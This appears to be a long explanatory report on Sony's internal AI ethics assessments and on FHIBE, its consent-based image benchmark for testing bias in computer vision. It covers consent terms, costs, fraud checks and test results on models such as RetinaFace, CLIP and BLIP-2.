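Sony decided in 2019 to assess all its AI products and began with electronics in 2021. It made the assessment part of the electronics division's quality management system, the procedures a product goes through before sale. Slides from 2023 by Sony's AI Ethics Office show the review taking place during planning, development, mass production and release, alongside checks on law, privacy, security and human rights. The office counted more than 100 assessments in 2022.

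Aibo, Sony's robot dog, shows what this could involve. It can recognise up to 100 faces and keeps learning through a cloud service. Sony's slides don't tie each document to a stage, but the process for a new Aibo would probably go roughly like this. At the planning stage, the team would explain what owners gain from face recognition and what could go wrong, for instance for a visitor who never agreed to it. During development, it would write a data card on the source and distribution of the training data and a model card on how well the software performs. It would also check whether accuracy differed between groups. Before release, it would prepare a transparency note on the conditions of use and likely errors. If something went wrong later, Sony would use stored logs to find the cause, explain who was responsible and, if necessary, apologise and pay compensation.

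The IMX500, an image sensor with AI processing on the chip, is harder to assess than Aibo because other companies may choose its purposes after Sony has sold it, too late for an assessor to examine them during planning. Sony's partners build their own services on the sensor, and a trial in Rome used it to monitor parking spaces and help protect pedestrians. Sony worked on an assessment process for the chip with Microsoft, its partner in a joint laboratory.

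### How far the rules reach

In 2023 Sony called electronics the first step and planned to extend the assessments to finance and entertainment. The guidelines already covered the whole group, and Xiang's remit now includes all its business units. But Sony's slides document a mandatory check before release only for electronics, and the 2023 plan does not show that the games, music and film businesses now assess each product in the same way.

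Sony spun off part of its financial arm on 1 October 2025, according to its results presentation *2025年度 第3四半期 連結業績概要* (2026). It no longer runs the business as a wholly owned subsidiary and now accounts for its remaining stake as an investment.

Generative AI has spread through offices across the group. New Breeze (2025), a Japanese telecommunications journal, reported that 210 group companies had used Sony's internal chat tool, Enterprise LLM, and that it had 50,000 active users in August 2025. The AI ethics department helped set the tool's rules, along with the security, privacy and legal departments. These rules are the clearest evidence that AI governance reaches beyond electronics, but they cover employees' use of a chatbot, and films or games made with AI raise other questions. In May 2026, the heads of Sony and PlayStation said that human creativity must stay at the centre of their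 AI strategy, according to Variety's *Sony, PlayStation Chiefs Detail AI Vision Amid Tariffs, Memory Crunch* (2026). This commitment sets a general direction but doesn't specify which uses of AI a studio should refuse.

Xiang's title changed in the same period. Sony AI still called her Global Head of AI Ethics on 11 December 2025, but MIT Sloan Management Review's *An Industry Benchmark for Data Fairness* (2026) introduced her in March as global head of AI governance. It also summarised her view that governance, not just principles, had become the real challenge as AI spread through products and daily work. The new title fits that view, but the title alone doesn't show that her powers have grown. The top of the committee's chain of command also changed when Hiroki Totoki became chief executive in April 2025, according to Sony's *Corporate Report 2025* (2025).

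### One person for research and oversight

Xiang's double role has a precedent. The title slide of Masahiro Fujita's *Sony Group AI Ethics Activity* lists him as both a senior researcher in the office that then served the ethics committee and a director of Sony AI. Xiang says the close link between research and compliance makes it easier to turn findings into guidance for product teams. Compliance work also informs the research. Xiang learned from Sony's internal reviews how hard it is to repair problems late in development, and her lab studies data collection, where many of them begin.

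The arrangement could also create conflicts. If her lab found a fault in a Sony product, she would have reason to publish it as a researcher but might prefer to fix it quietly as head of governance. Her team may also judge products with tests her lab designed, so a blind spot in the research could carry over into the reviews. Her policy proposals can affect Sony's interests too, since a privacy law that treated training images more leniently than images in a reference set would help any company that develops vision software. The article discloses her roles, and its argument doesn't depend on who employs her, but readers have reason to look for support from people without such a stake.

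Outside scrutiny could ease these worries. When *Sony believes this is key for its A.I. future* (Vanian, 2021) raised the possibility of window dressing, Xiang replied that Sony was acting early and voluntarily to stay competitive. More than 100 assessments in a year suggest a working process, but the 2023 slides describe no outside audit and give no number of products that Sony changed, delayed or refused. Outsiders can't tell from those figures whether the committee has ever used its power to stop a product. Sony (2026) announced in March that the Ethisphere Institute had named it one of the world's most ethical companies for the eighth year running, but that award rates general ethics and compliance, not Sony's AI assessments.

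Some other companies involve outsiders more visibly. NEC takes advice on AI governance from a council of external experts, and Microsoft publishes a transparency report on responsible AI. JEITA's *会員企業によるAI倫理に関する取組* (2026), the Japanese edition of the association's survey, describes an external committee at Fujitsu whose members include specialists in law, medicine and consumer affairs. Fujitsu shares the committee's discussions with its board. A company can ignore outside advisers and choose what its reports reveal, but Sony could add either safeguard without splitting Xiang's job.

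## FHIBE: a test for bias built from photographs given with consent

Xiang's argument meant that developers needed pictures of many kinds of people, and those people's consent. Sony AI tried to supply both with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE (pronounced "Feebee"). Xiang, Andrews and colleagues presented it in *Nature* on 5 November 2025, in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries or areas with 785 camera models.

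In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang said her team had expected that following the advice they and other researchers had been giving on ethical data collection would be fairly simple, but the project took about three years.

### What the participants agreed to

Sony hired data vendors, which recruited people online. Each participant could submit up to ten photographs of themselves, including old ones. Some photographs show a second person, who also had to sign a consent form.

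*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists what the vendors had to tell people beforehand, including the pay range, the public release of the images, and the risk that strangers might use them for deepfakes or fake dating profiles. The consent form also covered biometric data and its transfer to countries with weaker privacy protection. Sony withholds names and email addresses but doesn't promise anonymity, because the faces are public.

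Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum.

Participants can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their payment. Sony checks the person's identity, removes the pictures within 30 days and, where possible, replaces each with a picture of someone with the same pronouns, age group and regional ancestry. It issues a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old version to tell them to delete it. But Sony can't make users read the email, and participants accepted that withdrawing would not undo research or software already produced with their data.

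The terms of use allow developers to use FHIBE to test for bias and reduce it. Developers may not train models on it, except for tools that detect or mitigate bias. The terms also forbid testing systems meant for law enforcement or emotion recognition, and certain high-risk systems in areas such as work, education and immigration. This partly answers the worry that fairness research will improve surveillance, but it also means the maker of a police face-matching system can't use FHIBE to look for the kind of error that put Nijeer Parks in jail.

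### Why pronouns and ancestry

Participants supplied most of the labels, including their age, skin tone, hairstyle and what they were doing in the picture. Annotators added the labels that need consistent measurement, such as 33 points on the face and body, and outlines of 28 kinds of body part, clothing and accessory.

FHIBE records pronouns because people often share them publicly, while gender identity and sex can reveal something about a person's history or biology. Participants could decline to give their pronouns. A transgender woman and any other woman who uses "she" fall into the same group, so FHIBE can't show whether a model fails on transgender people in particular.

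FHIBE records ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. Someone with African and European grandparents might be Black on an American form and *parda* (mixed) on a Brazilian one, but their ancestry is the same in both places. Participants chose one or more of 20 subregions in five world regions.

Sony also asked participants for their height and weight and, optionally, whether they were disabled or pregnant. It publishes only totals for these answers, which protects the participants but prevents developers from using individual answers to check whether a system works worse for disabled people.

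Bystanders had not consented to being photographed, so annotators marked them, along with number plates, bank cards and similar details. An image generator then painted over the marked areas using the prompt "a high-resolution image with no humans or people in it". A tattoo or birthmark can identify someone even when their face is blurred, so blurring faces, though simpler, would not have been enough. Staff checked every picture by hand. About 10% of the images had something painted out. In the four tasks the team compared, models performed about as well on the altered images as on the originals.

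### Earlier test sets

FHIBE was not the first dataset for testing fairness in computer vision. Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* pointed out that Meta had released one called FACET in 2023. Meta had also paid people to appear in two sets of videos called Casual Conversations. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 datasets and found that only four mentioned the consent of the people shown.

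| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 10,318 photographs | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | About 32,000 photographs |
| People | 1,981 | 3,011 | 5,567 | About 50,000 marked, identities unknown |
| Consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of age and gender or pronoun labels | Participants | Participants | Participants | Annotators' judgment |
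| Outlines of people | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Share from Africa | 44.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Share from Europe | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 49.8% |
| Share from North America | 6.0% | 100% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The Casual Conversations videos mostly show the head and shoulders of someone indoors, facing the camera. They can test face detection, but not whether software can locate a person's knees or detect someone lying on the ground. FACET has pictures of whole bodies in varied places, but its makers used licensed photographs without asking the people in them, and annotators guessed their age and gender. FHIBE has full-body pictures of people who gave consent, but it includes far fewer people than either FACET or the second Casual Conversations set.

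### Results on eight vision tasks

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks. These were finding people, finding faces, locating joints and other body points, outlining bodies and clothing, labelling the parts of a face, checking whether two pictures show the same person, reconstructing a face from a compressed code, and sharpening a low-resolution face.

For seven of the tasks, the researchers scored each image and compared the median scores of different groups. They measured the gap as D = 1 − (worst group's median ÷ best group's median). If a model's median score is 0.80 for one group and 0.60 for another, D is 0.25.

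The analysis left out groups with fewer than ten people and set a strict threshold for significance, the usual 5% divided by the number of comparisons. With 20 groups there are 190 pairs, so a difference counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than about 0.026% of the time.

The groups on which models performed best more often included people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people with Asian ancestry. People over 50, people with darker skin and people with African ancestry appeared more often in the groups with the worst results. The gaps were largest when groups were defined by pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone together. Some of that increase is expected, because smaller groups have noisier medians and the best and worst results lie further apart among many groups than among a few.

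The pattern also differed between face detectors. RetinaFace did worst on people with he/him pronouns, African ancestry and type II skin, the second lightest of six types on a dermatology scale. MTCNN did best on people with she/her pronouns, African ancestry and type II skin, and worst on people with he/him pronouns, European ancestry and type IV skin. A company therefore can't assume that its detector has the biases found in another.

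FHIBE's detailed labels sometimes suggested why a model did worse on one group. RetinaFace detected the faces of people with he/him pronouns less reliably, partly because more of them were bald. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey and white facial hair badly.

### Tracing an error to hairstyles

A face verification model gives two photographs a similarity score and accepts them as the same person if the score passes a threshold. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people, then measured how many pairs of the same person it accepted. Three widely used models, ArcFace, CurricularFace and FaceNet, all did worse on people with she/her pronouns.

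To find out why, the team analyzed all 15,474 genuine pairs in FHIBE's face pictures and about 4.9 million difficult false ones, in which the two people used the same pronouns and had similar skin tones. They used a data-mining algorithm to find labels that often occurred with errors, then compared error rates across the values of those labels, alone and in combination with pronouns. They traced the gap to hairstyles, which varied more among people with she/her pronouns.

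A made-up example shows how hair could produce the whole difference. Suppose a model rejects 2% of genuine pairs when the hairstyle is the same in both pictures and 10% when it has changed, for men and women alike. If women's hair has changed in 60% of pairs and men's in 20%, the model rejects 6.8% of women's genuine pairs and 3.6% of men's. It looks biased against women, even though a change of hairstyle raises its error rate just as much for men.

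A developer who knows that hair contributes to the gap could make the model less sensitive to hairstyle, rather than collect many more photographs of women, as they might if they knew only about the gap. This might require less new personal data, which would ease the conflict between being "seen" and being "mis-seen".

The evidence is only correlational, and the researchers did not retrain a model to see whether the repair worked. The labels are also imperfect. When different vendors labelled the same images, they agreed only about 70% of the time on attributes such as hairstyle and pose, compared with over 90% on outlines and body points.

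### Why FHIBE and FACET disagree about skin tone

In tests of person detection, models did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE and on lighter-skinned people in FACET. A developer who used only one benchmark could correct a bias in the wrong direction.

Xiang and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each image's score from its labels, looking for other differences between the pictures that might affect detection. Pose, hugging, the shape of the image and the number of visible body points all helped predict the score. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone when they kept only images with many visible body points.

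This could explain why the benchmarks give opposite results. For example, a detector might find 95% of fully visible people and 75% of partly hidden people, regardless of skin colour. If 80% of the darker-skinned people in a dataset were fully visible but only 60% of the lighter-skinned people were, it would find 91% of the darker-skinned people and 87% of the lighter-skinned people. If those proportions were swapped, the results would be too.

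The explanation is convincing for FHIBE but less certain for FACET, because the researchers would need the same count of body points for FACET's pictures to confirm it. FHIBE's participants also reported their own skin tone, while FACET's annotators judged it on a different scale. Despite this result, the detector may still perform differently across skin tones when people are partly hidden, and a smaller set of images makes any real difference harder to detect.

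### Stereotypes in CLIP and BLIP-2

The team also tested two general models that connect pictures with text. CLIP, from OpenAI, scores how well a caption fits an image. Among captions that differed in gender, a neutral one scored highest for 69% of people with he/him pronouns and 38% of those with she/her pronouns, as if men were the default. CLIP also made more errors about people whose hair didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as men with long hair.

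CLIP disproportionately linked people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes, and people of African or Asian ancestry with rural ones. To check whether the backgrounds caused this, the researchers blacked out the people and ran the indoor-outdoor test again. CLIP became more accurate on indoor pictures and less accurate on outdoor ones. The presence of a person had apparently made CLIP more likely to label a picture as outdoors, especially when the person was of African ancestry.

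BLIP-2, a Salesforce model that answers questions about images, got pronouns wrong five times as often for people with she/her pronouns as for those with he/him. When asked why someone was likeable, it often gave answers such as "because she is a woman". When asked about people's occupations, it sometimes replied with "prostitute" or "drug dealer", and these replies varied with the person's pronouns and ancestry. The researchers also asked what crimes people had committed, which a photograph can't show. BLIP-2 gave toxic replies more often for people with African or Asian ancestry, darker skin or he/him pronouns.

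These models were old by the time of publication. CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, and some of the specialised models are older still. Their faults matter because developers still build on several of them, but the results are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would answer the same questions. FHIBE is free to download, so anyone who accepts the terms can test newer ones.

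### What a photograph cost

Sony paid its vendors about US$308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each. It published only 10,318 of them, so it paid vendors $29.90 per published image. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more, bringing the total to $758,500. That is $73.51 per published image, or about $383 per person photographed, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. By comparison, GeoDE, a dataset of photographs of objects from around the world, cost $1.08 per image.

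Sony rejected 6,868 images for poor quality or for not meeting the specifications, and another 5,855, a fifth of everything delivered, for problems with consent or copyright forms, which left 15,980. It then removed about 40 for minor labelling errors, offensive content and similar reasons, and 3,848 because someone other than the person pictured might have submitted them. These steps leave about 12,090 images, roughly 1,770 more than Sony published. Hutiri and Hoag mention that Sony also removed images at random from groups that had more than it needed, which may account for much of the difference.

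Xiang and colleagues accept that obtaining consent is expensive, but expect later projects to save time and money by reusing their procedures. In AI Magazine (2026), Xiang called the problem one of infrastructure and investment, not a technical limit. That is plausible for test sets, which can be small. It is less plausible for training sets, because 100 million photographs at $29.90 per usable picture would cost about $3 billion, even without the fixed costs.

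### Fair pay and false identities

Paying people well may also have attracted fraud. Vendors paid more where minimum wages were higher and offered extra for participants who were hard to recruit, such as older people. A dishonest participant could therefore earn more by submitting a stranger's photographs and claiming to be that person, which was easier because old pictures were allowed.

Sony removed 70 people from the dataset after an automated search for copies of their pictures online, and many more after manual checks. The team then took a random sample of 400 of the 2,017 people who remained and searched for their pictures by hand. They found pictures of 14 people (3.5%) online and removed those people too. If the same rate held among the other 1,617 people, about 57 more would have had pictures online.

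Some of those people may have posted the photographs themselves and submitted them honestly. The search could also have missed stolen pictures, such as those from private social media accounts. FHIBE may therefore include a few dozen people who never agreed to take part. Xiang and colleagues offer the right to withdraw as a further safeguard, but it helps only people who discover they are in the dataset.

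The checks also made the dataset less balanced. The people Sony removed were more likely to be older, to have lighter skin, and to have European, American or Oceanian ancestry. FHIBE already had too few older and lighter-skinned people.

### Who is missing

Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but the numbers it recruited were uneven. Only 4.4% of the images, about 450, come from Europe, which is few for a company testing a product it sells there. The large African share is still useful, because people in Africa barely appear in most other test sets.

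FHIBE has 1,234 groups if developers divide people by pronouns, age group, ancestry subregion and skin tone together. The largest group has 1,129 images, but the median group has nine, which may show only two people. Even if those nine images show nine different people, a model that fails 28% of the time would make no errors on them about once in 20 attempts. Developers can therefore use FHIBE to find problems in its larger groups, but not to show that a model is safe for the smallest ones.

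Participants had to answer two of three multiple-choice questions in English correctly, because the consent form and instructions were only in English. This made it more likely that they understood what they were signing, but it excluded many people who could have understood a translation. Sony also excluded children, as well as residents of mainland China, countries under American sanctions, and California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. It probably excluded the four states because of their privacy laws.

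The pictures are also less varied than those on the web. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a dataset contains. The score for a hundred pictures ranges from 1 if they are identical to 100 if they have nothing in common. FHIBE scored 70, compared with 29 and 42 for the two Casual Conversations datasets and 94 for FACET. FHIBE's subjects usually stand near the centre of the picture and close to the camera. This probably helps explain why models did better on it than on scraped datasets in many tasks, so a good score on FHIBE may overstate how well a product will work in a crowded street.

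### Use since the release

*Nature* put FHIBE on the cover and ran an editorial about it, as Sony AI (2025) noted in its review of the year. Xiang told MIT Sloan Management Review that more than 60 universities, companies and government bodies had downloaded FHIBE in the first couple of weeks.

Downloads don't show how many of those institutions tested a model, and some new research still uses older data. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) tested its method on FACET. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for high-stakes decisions, took its faces from UTKFace, which sorts people into White, Black, Asian, Indian and Other. FHIBE might have been unsuitable for that study anyway, because users are banned from testing certain high-risk systems with it.

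The public evidence that Sony uses FHIBE comes from Xiang. Several business units that develop computer vision tried FHIBE before its release. She told AIhub that FHIBE results had begun to appear in the ethics assessments her office reviews, but she did not name a product that Sony had changed because of the results.

There is no public count of withdrawals. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* still listed 10,318 images in June 2026, but Sony tries to replace every picture it removes, so the total could stay the same even after people withdraw.
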